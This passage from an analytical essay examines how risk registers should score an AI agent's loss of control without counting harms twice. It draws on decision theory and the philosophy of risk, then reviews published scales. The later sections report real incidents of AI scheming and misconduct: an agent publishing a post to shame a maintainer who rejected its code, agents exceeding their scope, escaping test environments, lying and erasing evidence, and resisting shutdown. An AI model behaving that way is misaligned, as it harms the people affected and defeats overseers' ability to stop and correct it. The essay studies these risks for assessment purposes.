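The same thing can happen in the company's register. Suppose the agent has an 11% chance of making a mistake that would cause an outage, and engineers who can intervene would catch ten out of eleven such mistakes. That would explain why the chance of an outage is 1% with control and 11% without it. The 10 units then already measure the value of being able to correct mistakes, so a separate entry for "lost ability to correct the agent" would count that value twice and raise the total to 20.

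A separate entry is justified if the estimates left out the engineers' ability to step in. If an assessor estimated the chance with control intact by assuming that the engineers would never step in, the chance would be 11% with or without control, and the component would be zero. Correcting the estimate for intact control to 1% would be better than adding a new entry. Control also lets people take up opportunities. If there is a 20% chance that a cheaper supplier appears during the nine days, and the company could save 5 units by redirecting the agent, losing control costs it 1 unit on average. The figure for outages doesn't include that loss, so the company should list it separately.

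Permanent loss of control would deprive people of options that nobody can list yet. Carlsmith has a similar concern, that humans might lose control before they are mature enough to choose wisely among possible futures, including futures in which they share power with AI. If an assessor measures the size of the catastrophe by the drop in the value of the futures open to people, that measure already includes the lost options, and adding extra severity for irreversibility would count them twice.

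### Whether exposure to risk is itself a harm

So far the risk of an outage has counted only because an outage would cause damage. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that exposure to a risk is a harm even if the damage never happens. If they are right, the nine days harmed the company's customers even in a year without an outage, and the severity scale may need another entry for that exposure.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) asks whether a pedestrian, Adam, is harmed by the risk when a drunk driver, Beth, narrowly misses him and he never notices her. The case leaves out distress on purpose. *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a Jotwell review of work by the philosopher John Oberdiek, explains that an effect such as distress cannot show that risk matters in itself. Rowe names Oberdiek and the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein among those who think a risk can be a harm.

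One way to set out the argument is:

1. Something harms a person if it sets back one of their legitimate interests.
2. People have a legitimate interest in not being at risk, as well as in not being injured.
3. Exposure to a risk sets back that interest even if no injury follows.
4. So exposure to a risk is itself a harm.

Most of the disagreement is about whether people have this separate interest and whether a risk can set it back. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defends the conclusion that exposure to risk is itself a harm. An essay in the student law journal Lex Loci (2013) says she puts exposure to risk on a par with outcomes such as physical injury.

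The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects that risk may only reflect what people don't know. As Lex Loci recounts the argument, in a deterministic world someone with full information could tell from the start which people a danger would injure and which would never suffer any setback to their health. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcomes such as injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute.

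Her reply shows that Perry has not refuted the separate interest, but it gives no reason to believe that the interest exists. The cloud company has particular reason to doubt it, because its 11% mostly reflects ignorance about traffic, worn parts and the agent's behaviour. An engineer who knew all of these might put the chance near 0% or near 100%.

Rowe denies that a risk can set back anyone's interests, whether the risk is a matter of someone's evidence or a real chance in the world. Stefánsson answered in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024) that a real chance can be a harm, if such chances are understood in the right way. Stefánsson's example is a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. Many people would say that something was wrong with her all along. But this may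 be because her heart was physically damaged, whereas Adam had no such physical condition.

If Perry and Rowe are right, the severity scale needs no entry for exposure. The figure of 10 units is still valid, because it is a forecast of outage damage and does not depend on risk being a harm. If the year passes without an outage, the company records no outage damage in its incident review, but 10 units was still the right figure beforehand.

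Exposing people to risk can be wrong even if it does not harm them. Rowe allows for this, and *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2021) argues that risk is rarely or never harmful, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023; a different Perry) proposes making people liable for unreasonable risks that injure nobody. A company that accepts these views could note in its register that it exposed customers to a risk without their consent, and leave the severity score unchanged.

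If risk is a harm, its size has to be measured by something other than the added chance of an outage times the damage an outage would do. That calculation gives the same 10 units again, and adding them would double the score for a single risk. Oberdiek's explanation is that a risk closes off safe options and so reduces people's autonomy. On that view, the harm resembles the loss of self-direction that the intrinsic component measures, and the company should check whether that component's 4 units already cover it.

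In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the less popular view that a risk can harm people who do not want to be exposed to it. This suggests asking how much they would pay to avoid the risk. If the company would pay 12 units to remove a risk with an expected damage of 10, the extra 2 units are not part of the expected damage. They may reflect ordinary caution about large losses more than harm from exposure, but the company can still record them once.

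### Scoring a range

A practical objection is that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to use them. Carlsmith's overall estimate ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may also overrate much-discussed dangers. Multiplying such guesses can produce a number that looks far more exact than it is.

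The formula also works with ranges. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and for the lowest and highest plausible values, then run simulations with many combinations of inputs to show the spread of results. To check whether a reviewer was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with many past incidents to learn from.

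Suppose the company's experts put the chance of an outage between 3% and 30% after loss of control, and between 0.5% and 2% with control intact. Pairing the low end of each range with the high end of the other gives a component between 1 and 29.5 units. That is probably too wide, because fragile servers would make both chances high and sturdy ones would make both low. Pairing low with low and high with high gives 2.5 to 28 units. If the company would repair the off switch for anything above 2 units, it can act without knowing more, because the whole range is above that threshold. It would need better evidence if its threshold were 20 units, which falls within the range.

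The company could gather some of that evidence by disabling the off switch on a copy of its services and counting the outages. Srivastava calculates that 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, while getting below 1% takes 299. This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which may not hold if the agent behaves differently in a test.

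Nobody can run such trials for the disempowerment of humanity, and an honest probability range may be too wide to settle any decision. The assessor should still record the range or state that there is no estimate, because a blank counts as zero when the register's entries are added up, even if the assessor's range starts at 1%.

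## When counting both counts the same harm twice

The company now has two figures for nine days without control of its agent: 4 units for the loss of control itself and 10 for the added outage damage. A critic might object to entering both:

1. The severity scale adds a score for loss of control itself to a score for the damage that may follow.
2. Both scores respond to the same feared damage.
3. So that damage raises the total twice.

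The argument is valid, but its second premise is not true of every pair of scores. It is false in the running example, where the 4 units measure the harm when no outage follows and so include no outage damage. The correct severity is 4 + 10 = 14. The critic would be right about a company whose staff chose their figure by imagining an outage.

Double counting means letting the same harm raise the total more than once. Giving one event two scores is not necessarily double counting, because one event can cause two different harms. If a kitchen fire destroys the cooker and injures the cook, listing both counts each harm once.

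An assessor can use the definition to test for double counting by imagining that one of the harms cannot happen, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring the event again. The total should fall by the expected size of that harm and no more. If a backup supplier made outages impossible, the 10 units would disappear and the 4 would stay, so the total should fall by 10. If it fell by 18, 8 units of outage damage must have been counted twice.

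An assessor who finds the critic persuasive may delete the 4 units to be safe. If control matters in itself, the resulting severity score is 10 instead of 14, almost 30% too low. The error could be much larger for a system that decides who receives welfare benefits. If its unaccountable power over claimants scored 40 units and the expected wrong payments scored 10, deleting the intrinsic component would remove four fifths of the severity.

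### Wanted for itself or for what it brings

Decision analysts have long dealt with double counting by asking why people want each thing on a list. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for oil and gas engineers, Ralph Keeney calls an objective fundamental if it is important in itself, as life and health are. A means objective is important only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one.

In Keeney's pipeline example, following the authorised safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which helps prevent accidents, which helps prevent deaths and environmental damage. Someone comparing two pipeline routes should score the deaths and the environmental damage. If they also score the procedures and the accidents, they give extra credit for the same lives saved, which Keeney says "would constitute double counting".

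Keeney recommends asking "Why do I care about this value?" to tell the two kinds of objective apart. A manager who wants to be able to stop the agent might answer that the services could otherwise go down, which makes control a means. Preventing an outage is also a means in Keeney's terms, because people do it to avoid lost revenue, repair costs and harm to customers. The 100 units stand for all of these.

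Keeney's term "means objective" covers things that matter only for what they bring about, but control can be useful and also matter for itself. The company therefore has to split the value of control between the two scores. The outages that control prevents belong in the 10 units, and the value people would still place on control if it prevented nothing belongs in the 4. Keeney's rule excludes a further score for the usefulness of control, but allows a score for control itself.

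Whether counting both counts the same harm twice can also depend on who uses the score. A summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* notes that an end in one decision can be a means in another. Keeping the off switch working may be the whole purpose of the job for the team that maintains it, while the company sees the switch mostly as a way to avoid damage. If the company copies the team's severity score into its own register, it may count loss of the switch as a harm in itself, even though it values the switch mostly as a means.

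Leaving out a fundamental objective is a common mistake too. Keeney reports research in which people typically listed only half of the values that mattered in decisions important to them. The values they missed were about as important to them as those they listed. So an assessor shouldn't assume that a shorter list is safer.

### When two harms add up

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, lists conditions that a set of criteria should meet, taken from a 1976 book by Keeney and Howard Raiffa. One is non-redundancy, meaning that no two criteria duplicate each other. A business that compares offices by both distance from its customers and travel time to them largely breaks this condition, because nearness counts twice. A textbook chapter, *Decisions involving multiple objectives*, explains that such duplication can give an objective too much weight in the final decision.

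Another condition is that people can judge one criterion without knowing how the others turn out. Morton's example is a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but who cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Their values can't simply be added, because the buyer mainly wants somewhere to exercise. Morton suggests scoring access to exercise instead. The cloud company would face the same problem if it scored a broken off switch and a failure to disconnect the agent from the network as two losses of control. If either the switch or disconnection is enough to stop the agent, the company should score whether anyone can stop it.

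When outcomes are uncertain, adding requires a stricter condition called additive independence. It concerns whether people mind two harms occurring together more, or less, than they mind them occurring apart. One way to check is to offer a choice between two gambles:

- a 50% chance of both the nine days without control and an outage, and a 50% chance of neither
- a 50% chance of the nine days alone, and a 50% chance of an outage alone

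Each gamble gives a 50% chance of each harm, so if the harms are 4 and 100 units, both gambles have an expected harm of 52 units. Someone indifferent between the gambles has preferences that satisfy additive independence, at least for these two harms. Someone who prefers the second gamble thinks the two harms together are worse than their sum.

For example, people might give up 4 units to avoid the nine days if there is no outage that year, but 10 units if there is one, because they particularly dislike being helpless while the services are down. The extra 6 units apply only if both the nine days and an outage occur. After control is lost, the chance of an outage is 11%, so the severity is 4 + 10 + 0.11 × 6 = 14.66 units.

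*Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of course notes, gives a general formula for two attributes. Applied to harms, it is:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ measure how bad each harm is, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst case, and u measures the two together on the same scale. k₁ and k₂ are the shares of the worst combined case that each harm would produce alone. In the example, the worst combined case is 4 + 100 + 6 = 110 units, so k₁ is 4/110, k₂ is 100/110, and the last term has weight 6/110. If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term disappears and simple addition is correct.

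Keeney (1975) says in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that such formulas may be good approximations even when their assumptions do not hold exactly. That seems right for the cloud agent, since the simple sum of 14 is less than 5% below 14.66. The sum would be a poor approximation if the two harms were several times worse together than apart.

People asked for scores often reveal a problem unprompted. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) advises analysts to take notice when someone will not give a judgment because "it depends" on another criterion. An engineer may say that how bad the nine days were depends on whether the services went down. The company can then ask for two figures, one for a year with no outage and one for a year with an outage that would have happened anyway. If the figures are 4 and 10, the harms are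 worse together. If they are 4 and 104, the engineer has included the outage itself in the second figure.

### Fear of the outage in the intrinsic score

The most direct way to double count is to include expected damage in the intrinsic component. Suppose the company's scorers put the harm of losing control at 12 units, and 8 of these reflect the outage they fear. Adding the 10 units for outages gives 22, which is 57% more than the correct total of 14 (4 + 10).

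Broad questions make double counting more likely. *Choosing the Attributes* warns that, when choosing a computer, a score for "general impressions" would almost certainly include some of its speed, reliability and noise, which already have their own scores. "How serious would it be to lose control of the agent?" is similarly broad. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues tell experts who rate the importance of an objective to leave out values that belong to other objectives. The company could tell its scorers to leave out outages, although they may find that hard.

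The company cannot correct the 12 units afterwards by subtracting the 10. That would leave 2, which is too low, because the scorers' informal guess about outages was 8. Averaging several scorers' entries does not fix the problem either. If half of them enter 12 and half enter 4, the average is 8 and the total is 18, so some outage damage is still counted twice.

The word "fear" can also mislead the person checking the scores. If the 8 units measure how distressed the staff would be during the nine days, they are a separate harm and the total of 22 is correct, though the distress belongs with the consequences. The backup-supplier test may not settle this, because staff who knew that outages were impossible might also stop worrying. It is better to ask the scorers whether the 8 units measure the damage itself or the distress of waiting for it.

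*Decisions involving multiple objectives* suggests finding redundant attributes by deleting one and seeing whether the best choice changes. If it doesn't, the attribute is unnecessary. This is a sensible way to shorten a list, but it can give the wrong answer about double counting. Suppose the register also has a row for data leaks, with an expected harm of 0.35 units a year. At a severity of 22, loss of control comes to 0.02 × 22 = 0.44 units a year and ranks above the leaks. Deleting the 12 units lowers it to 0.20, below the leaks. Because the ranking changes, the company would keep all 12 units, even though two thirds of them are a duplicate. With the correct 4 units instead, loss of control comes to 0.28 and ranks below the leaks whether or not the company deletes them, so the company would discard a genuine harm.

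Another tempting check is to see whether the two scores rise and fall together. A company with twenty AI systems might find that those with high intrinsic scores also have high consequence scores. Marttunen and colleagues give three possible explanations for such a pattern, with examples from water management:

- The two objectives overlap, as the ecological quality of a lake overlaps with its water quality.
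- One is a means to the other, as when reducing the phosphorus that enters a lake helps to prevent algae from taking over.
- Both have a common cause, as when badly repaired sewers both contaminate groundwater and break.

Broad permissions could raise both the score for an AI system's loss of control and the score for its consequences. A system with access to everything may intrude more on what people are entitled to decide, and may also do more damage when nobody can stop it. In that case both harms are real and belong in the total. When the two scores rise together, it is worth asking the scorers what harm they meant each one to count, but the pattern alone is not enough reason to delete a score.

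### One outage in two rows

The company can also double count even when every severity score is correct, because its register has a row for loss of control and probably another for major outages.

For simplicity, suppose that any loss of control happens at the start of the year. The chance of an outage is 11% in the 2% of years when control is lost, and 1% in the other 98%. The overall chance of an outage is therefore 0.02 × 0.11 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.2%.

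| Row | Calculation | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.02 × 14 | 0.28 |
| Major outage | 0.012 × 100 | 1.20 |
| Sum of the rows | | 1.48 |
| Correct total | 0.02 × 4 + 0.012 × 100 | 1.28 |

The difference is 0.20 units, the expected damage from outages caused by loss of control. The loss-of-control row includes it as 0.02 × 10, and the outage row includes it again.

Each row is correct on its own. If the company never lost control of the agent, it would avoid 0.28 units of harm a year. If it prevented all outages, it would avoid 1.20. These are the right figures for deciding whether either measure alone is worth its price. But doing both would avoid only 1.28 units, because both measures would prevent some of the same outages. The company makes a mistake only if it adds the rows, for instance to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

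The error grows with the number of rows that loss of control affects. If the agent could also delete data, leak it and run up bills, and each of these had its own row, the register would count part of each harm twice. The second count may even be in another document. The Government Analysis Function warns against counting the same benefit once in money and again as something that money cannot measure. A company could make a similar mistake with a harm by including the cost of an outage in its financial forecast and scoring "service disruption" separately in its risk register.

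### Adding level numbers

Many severity scales use levels instead of amounts, and each level often covers a tenfold range. On one such scale, level 1 covers 0.1 to 1 unit, level 2 covers 1 to 10, level 3 covers 10 to 100, and so on. The company's 4 units are at level 2 and its 10 units are at the bottom of level 3. An assessor who adds the level numbers gets level 5, which starts at 1,000 units. The true total of 14 units is at level 3, so the assessor's answer is at least 71 times too high.

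The total is wrong because each step up the scale multiplies the harm by ten, so the level numbers work like logarithms, and adding them multiplies the amounts of harm. The error is worse because the scale does not give a harmless event a score of zero. Morton recommends giving "do nothing" a score of zero when several options can go ahead together, so that their combined value equals the sum of their separate values. Without a zero of this kind, the level numbers of trivial harms can add up to the level of a disaster. Five harms of 0.15 units each are at level 1, and their total of 0.75 units is still level 1, but their level numbers add up to 5.

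This is not strictly double counting, because the two scores measure different harms and the total includes each harm only once. It is easy to mistake for double counting because entering both scores makes the total far too high. Dropping one score would leave the company at level 3, which is correct here only by coincidence. If each component came to 60 units, both would be at level 3 but the true total of 120 would be at level 4, so dropping one score would understate the severity.

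The assessor should add the amounts and then look up the level. An assessor who knows only the levels can add the ends of their ranges to find the lowest and highest possible totals. For example, a harm of 1 to 10 units and another of 10 to 100 total between 11 and 110 units, which is level 3 or the very bottom of level 4.

### One outcome under two names

In all the examples so far, the later damage is a separate event from the loss of control. The agent can be out of control for nine days without an outage, and an outage can happen while the engineers are fully in charge. Loss of control makes an outage more likely, so it can cause one.

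Sometimes the first event constitutes the second rather than causing it, meaning that both names refer to the same state of affairs. A burst pipe causes a flood, so a householder could reasonably list the broken pipe and the flood as separate losses. But two feet of water in the living room is the flood, so listing both would count one loss twice.

A risk register can double count permanent human disempowerment. If people everywhere permanently lose the ability to influence what AI systems do with the world, an assessor may score this as the most extreme loss of control, then add a score for the existential catastrophe it "leads to". But if the catastrophe is simply this permanent loss of influence, the event and its outcome are the same, and the register should score them once.

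An assessor can test for double counting by imagining that one harm is absent and checking whether the other can still be scored. The nine days could still be given a score if outages were impossible. But if the catastrophe is the permanent disempowerment itself, neither can be imagined without the other, so scoring both counts the same harm twice.

"Catastrophe" often covers more than the loss of influence, so the overlap is partial. Suppose an assessor values a catastrophe at 1,000 units, with 600 for the permanent loss of influence and 400 for the hunger and early deaths expected to follow. Adding another 600 for loss of control in itself would bring the total to 1,600, although the harm is still 1,000. Counting only the loss of control would give 600 and miss the hunger and deaths. The assessor has to separate the loss of influence from the harms it causes and count each once.

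### Disempowered but living well

It is harder to know what to enter if people are permanently disempowered but AI systems reliably keep them healthy, comfortable and among friends. No hunger or early deaths follow, so if this is a catastrophe, it must be because of the disempowerment itself.

One argument that losing control is a catastrophe rests on what control involves. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, being in control depends as much on choosing goals as on achieving them. People whose AI systems look after them may get what they want but have no part in choosing society's goals. The paper also counts being unable to change one's goals as a way of losing control. If AI systems fixed society's goals in one century, people who disagreed in the next could not change them. Gruetzemacher expects irreversible loss of control to lock people into the resulting future indefinitely,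 so every later generation would suffer the same loss.

Another argument compares the future people have with the ones they could have had. If an existential catastrophe is a drastic fall in the value of the futures open to civilisation, a pleasant future can still be catastrophic because a far better one was available. This argument depends on how well people would have done by themselves. If they would probably have done worse, the comparison favours disempowerment. The argument is also about results, so it does not show that losing control is bad in itself.

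One argument against calling permanent disempowerment a catastrophe is that most people today have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, and few regard their lives as ruined for that reason. They care more about having a say over their homes, work and friendships, and they might keep that say even if they were disempowered. However, people today can still join with others to change the course of their society, even if each person's influence is tiny, and permanent disempowerment would end that possibility for everyone.

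Another objection is that "catastrophe" is a judgment about a whole outcome. People might lose control, which has real value, but gain much more in health, safety and wealth. Someone could therefore give the loss of control a high intrinsic score and still deny that the outcome is a catastrophe.

Much of this disagreement is about what living well includes. Permanently disempowered people can live fully well if comfort, health and friendship are enough, but not if a good life also requires a share in deciding how society is run. Those who accept the broader view still have to decide how much that share is worth compared with everything else, and neither side has a way to measure it. The loss would be permanent and would affect everyone, which is a good reason to give it a substantial score, but it is not clear that it outweighs all benefits, however large.

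Assessors can avoid double counting without agreeing on how bad permanent disempowerment would be if people still lived good lives. One might consider it a catastrophe and score it at 1,000 units, while another might consider it a regrettable tradeoff and score it at 50. Each should enter their figure once. If they think the good lives might not last, they should add the expected hardship separately, after subtracting the hardship they would expect with humans still in charge.

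## How published AI scales and laws score loss of control

Before a company uses a published scale in its register instead of writing its own, it has to find out whether the scores measure loss of control, damage or both. If a published score already includes damage and the company adds its own 10 units for outages, it counts some of that damage twice. If the score covers only damage, the total will omit the 4 units for nine days without control.

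The scales' labels are a poor guide to what the scales measure. One organisation's "severity levels" mostly record where people have seen a behaviour, and another's "persistence" axis measures money.

### Scales that count only damage

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. A language model reads the reports and gives each incident a level, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. MIT adapted ten of the categories from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. MIT added the other three, which are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

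None of the tracker's 13 categories is loss of control. If nobody could stop the cloud company's agent for nine days and nothing broke, the incident would be rated Negligible in every category, apart from any psychological harm to the engineers. If the services went down, the level would reflect only the harm from the outage. The tracker is therefore easy to combine with a separate score for control, because its levels don't already count loss of control.

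The scale rates single incidents, and MIT warns that it misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement. It would also miss a slow loss of human influence spread over thousands of decisions, since no single decision would look like an incident.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar scale to survey 272 experts on 24 AI risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, publishes the definitions for all ten categories. Two of them, shortened, are:

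| Level | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under $10,000 | No more than minor violations |
| Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions |
| Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
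| Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under the category for democratic norms, a loss of political control can count as catastrophic even if it causes no deaths or financial damage. The scale therefore covers part of what Bales calls disenfranchisement. It has no category for losing control of an AI system, so an expert could count that only through its effects on institutions, rights, money, health and so on. The financial column also leaves a gap between Severe and Catastrophic, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

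If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. An event that cost $50 million and exposed the data of 500 people would be Substantial because of the money, and the Minor privacy breach would add nothing. This prevents overlapping categories from raising the score twice, but it also ignores every smaller harm.

One of the survey's 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, had no category of its own, so Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the category for human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and several noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a judgment of how important the risk was. Raters would probably have the same trouble scoring loss of control as a harm in itself on this scale.

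The scale prevents double counting within a single risk, but a reader can still double count by adding risks together. Assuming organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and a 21.0% chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that these risks overlap because an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both. Adding the two figures would count some of the same catastrophes twice, as the cloud company does when it adds the rows for loss of control and outages.

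### Severity and persistence

A loss of control can last an hour or for ever, so a scale might reasonably score persistence as well as severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, scores both. It defines severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence as how hard it is to interrupt the "harm trajectory", the course of damage that the AI system has set off.

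Persistence, as they define it, has two parts: the difficulty of preventing the AI system from taking further unintended actions that cause harm, and the difficulty of stopping the harmful process it has already started. Only the first part is about control of the system. If an AI system helped to release a virus, engineers might switch the system off within an hour while the virus went on spreading for two years. The event would be very persistent, although people had regained control of the system almost at once.

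Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic cost, and plotted each on a graph of severity against persistence. Both axes use the same formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, the figure used for human extinction, scores 100. Each increase of about 6.8 points means ten times the cost.

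They entered the same cost on both axes for each scenario, so the graph contains only one measurement per scenario. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ in general, but consider them nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

Their argument for using cost as a measure of persistence is that longer events cost more, and they cite research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. But if a blackout costs more because it lasts longer, a complete estimate of its cost already includes the effect of its length. A company that copied both scores into its register and added them would count the whole cost twice. Stix and colleagues do not add them. They use the graph to divide loss of control into three degrees:

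- Deviation causes "some harm or inconvenience" and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is "maximally severe and permanent", as human extinction would be.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation. The cloud company's $100 million outage would score 54 on both axes and count as a Deviation.

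Nine days without control that caused no damage would have no cost to plot, so using cost as a proxy for persistence leaves out the loss of control. Under the written definition of persistence, which includes control, the event should still score something, because the agent was as hard to stop on those days as it would have been during an outage.

A separate score for persistence would make sense if it measured how long people went without control, regardless of the damage. Being unable to stop the agent for nine weeks is presumably worse than for nine days, even if the services run perfectly throughout. Time spent repairing the services afterwards should count as part of the harm from the outage, because people may be fully in control while they do it.

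Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", but their upper boundary partly includes it. They describe this boundary, which they call an existential catastrophe, as the point at which humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense", yet they place it on the graph by its economic cost. If people permanently lost control of their future while AI systems kept them rich, the loss would fit this description but have little or no economic cost to plot. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could measure severity by effects on health or wellbeing instead. A wellbeing measure would count any distress the loss caused, but it would give a score of zero to a loss that nobody noticed.

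### Warning levels that combine control and harm

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, designed its scale to warn governments and AI companies before control is gone. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes seven "indicators", meaning behaviours that may signal an approaching loss of control:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised resource acquisition
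- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that its developers did not intend
- drift in a model's behaviour over time

The level depends on who has seen these behaviours, where, and with what results.

| Level | Main criteria, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indicators observed in research, testing or real use |
| 1, Low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
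| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, High | Several incidents in real use with consistent patterns; two or more indicators in the same system or context; more frequent or sophisticated behaviour |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; "measurable harm has occurred"; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
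| 5, Emergency | Controls "fundamentally compromised", corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system pursuing misaligned aims with cascading effects |

IST calls these severity levels, but levels 1 to 3 mostly depend on how often the behaviours occur and whether they have spread from the laboratory to real use. In a risk register, that evidence would mainly affect the likelihood rating. Damage becomes an explicit criterion only at level 4.

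At the top of the scale, control and damage are hard to separate. Suppose an AI system has disabled every means of stopping it but has not yet harmed anyone. It meets the level 4 criterion about undermining safety mechanisms, but it does not clearly reach level 5, because one description of that level requires harm at scale and the other requires cascading effects. People have already lost all control at level 4, so the system would reach level 5 by causing damage.

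IST also leaves unclear how many of the criteria an incident must meet, because it separates them with semicolons and "and/or". If one is enough, an agent that deletes a file worth $500 reaches level 4, because measurable harm has occurred. If an incident must meet all the criteria in the group that mentions harm, a single incident can never qualify through that group, however grave, because one incident cannot be widespread.

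In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the report's authors, explains the step from level 3 to level 4 more simply, as a matter of whether people can still reverse the situation. That would be a useful criterion for a scale of control, and a note to the schema describes a threshold beyond which only "destructive measures" can return a system to a safe state. But the listed criteria for level 4 don't include reversibility, and people can easily reverse some incidents that meet them. For example, a company might restore a deleted database from a backup within the hour.

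For the cloud company, nine uneventful days would count as an isolated incident in real use, which is level 2. If the services failed on the fifth day, the outage would be measurable harm and would raise the incident to level 4, if meeting one criterion is enough. If the company then used level 4 as its score for loss of control and added the outage separately, it would count the outage twice, because the outage alone had raised the level from 2 to 4.

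### Scores for what the AI system did

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) score behaviour and harm separately. They collected posts on X that showed conversations with AI systems or records of what AI agents had done, and identified 698 separate incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. A system schemes when it covertly pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users intend. Scheming can be a step towards loss of control, although the user may still be able to switch the system off.

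A language model gave each post a scheming score from 0 to 9 and a harm score from 0 to 6. The harm score depends on consequences, so level 0 applies if the behaviour did no harm, even if "response to the scheming behavior itself may have been warranted". Level 3 is for consequences that required a non-routine response, and level 6 is for global and irrecoverable ones. The instructions define seven levels but allow only five answers, from "none" to "very high", so the model could not report a catastrophe, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents.

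The scheming score rates "the overall strength and credibility of the evidence" that scheming or something like it occurred, so it is not a severity score either. A company that used it as one would rank a well-documented minor incident above a grave but poorly documented one. Severity affects only the higher scores. A 6 is for well-evidenced behaviour that is limited in scope or severity, and an 8 is for behaviour that is more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert.

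Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scheming scores on 52 posts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with the consensus of two human experts was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. The check used the scheming rubric, so it does not show how reliable the harm scores are.

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. An AI agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming them. In explaining why the incident is concerning, Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the agent's behaviour, which took several steps and went against its owner's intentions. They also cite the material harm to the maintainer and the threat to important infrastructure that resulted.

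Behaviour can score an 8 without those results if it is clearly strategic, but a rater could read "more severe" as including them. By the same test for double counting, if nobody had read the blog post, the harm score should be lower but the scheming score should still be 8. If a rater would lower both, adding the two scores would count the harm to the maintainer twice.

Some of the other incidents show why separate scores are useful. An AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud business deleted and recreated a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent, managing a cryptocurrency fund, sent a stranger tokens worth about $270,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think limited ability may explain the damage in both cases better than scheming does. A combined score would make these incidents look similar to strategic behaviour that did much less damage.

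METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI systems, scores AI agent incidents on overreach and deception but not on damage. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and has added to it since. METR (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted test environment. Deception covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence.

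Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tiers are for agents that stayed within the task, higher tiers are for agents that got past routine security or monitoring, and the top tiers are for agents that could resist an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Within each tier, a language model scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

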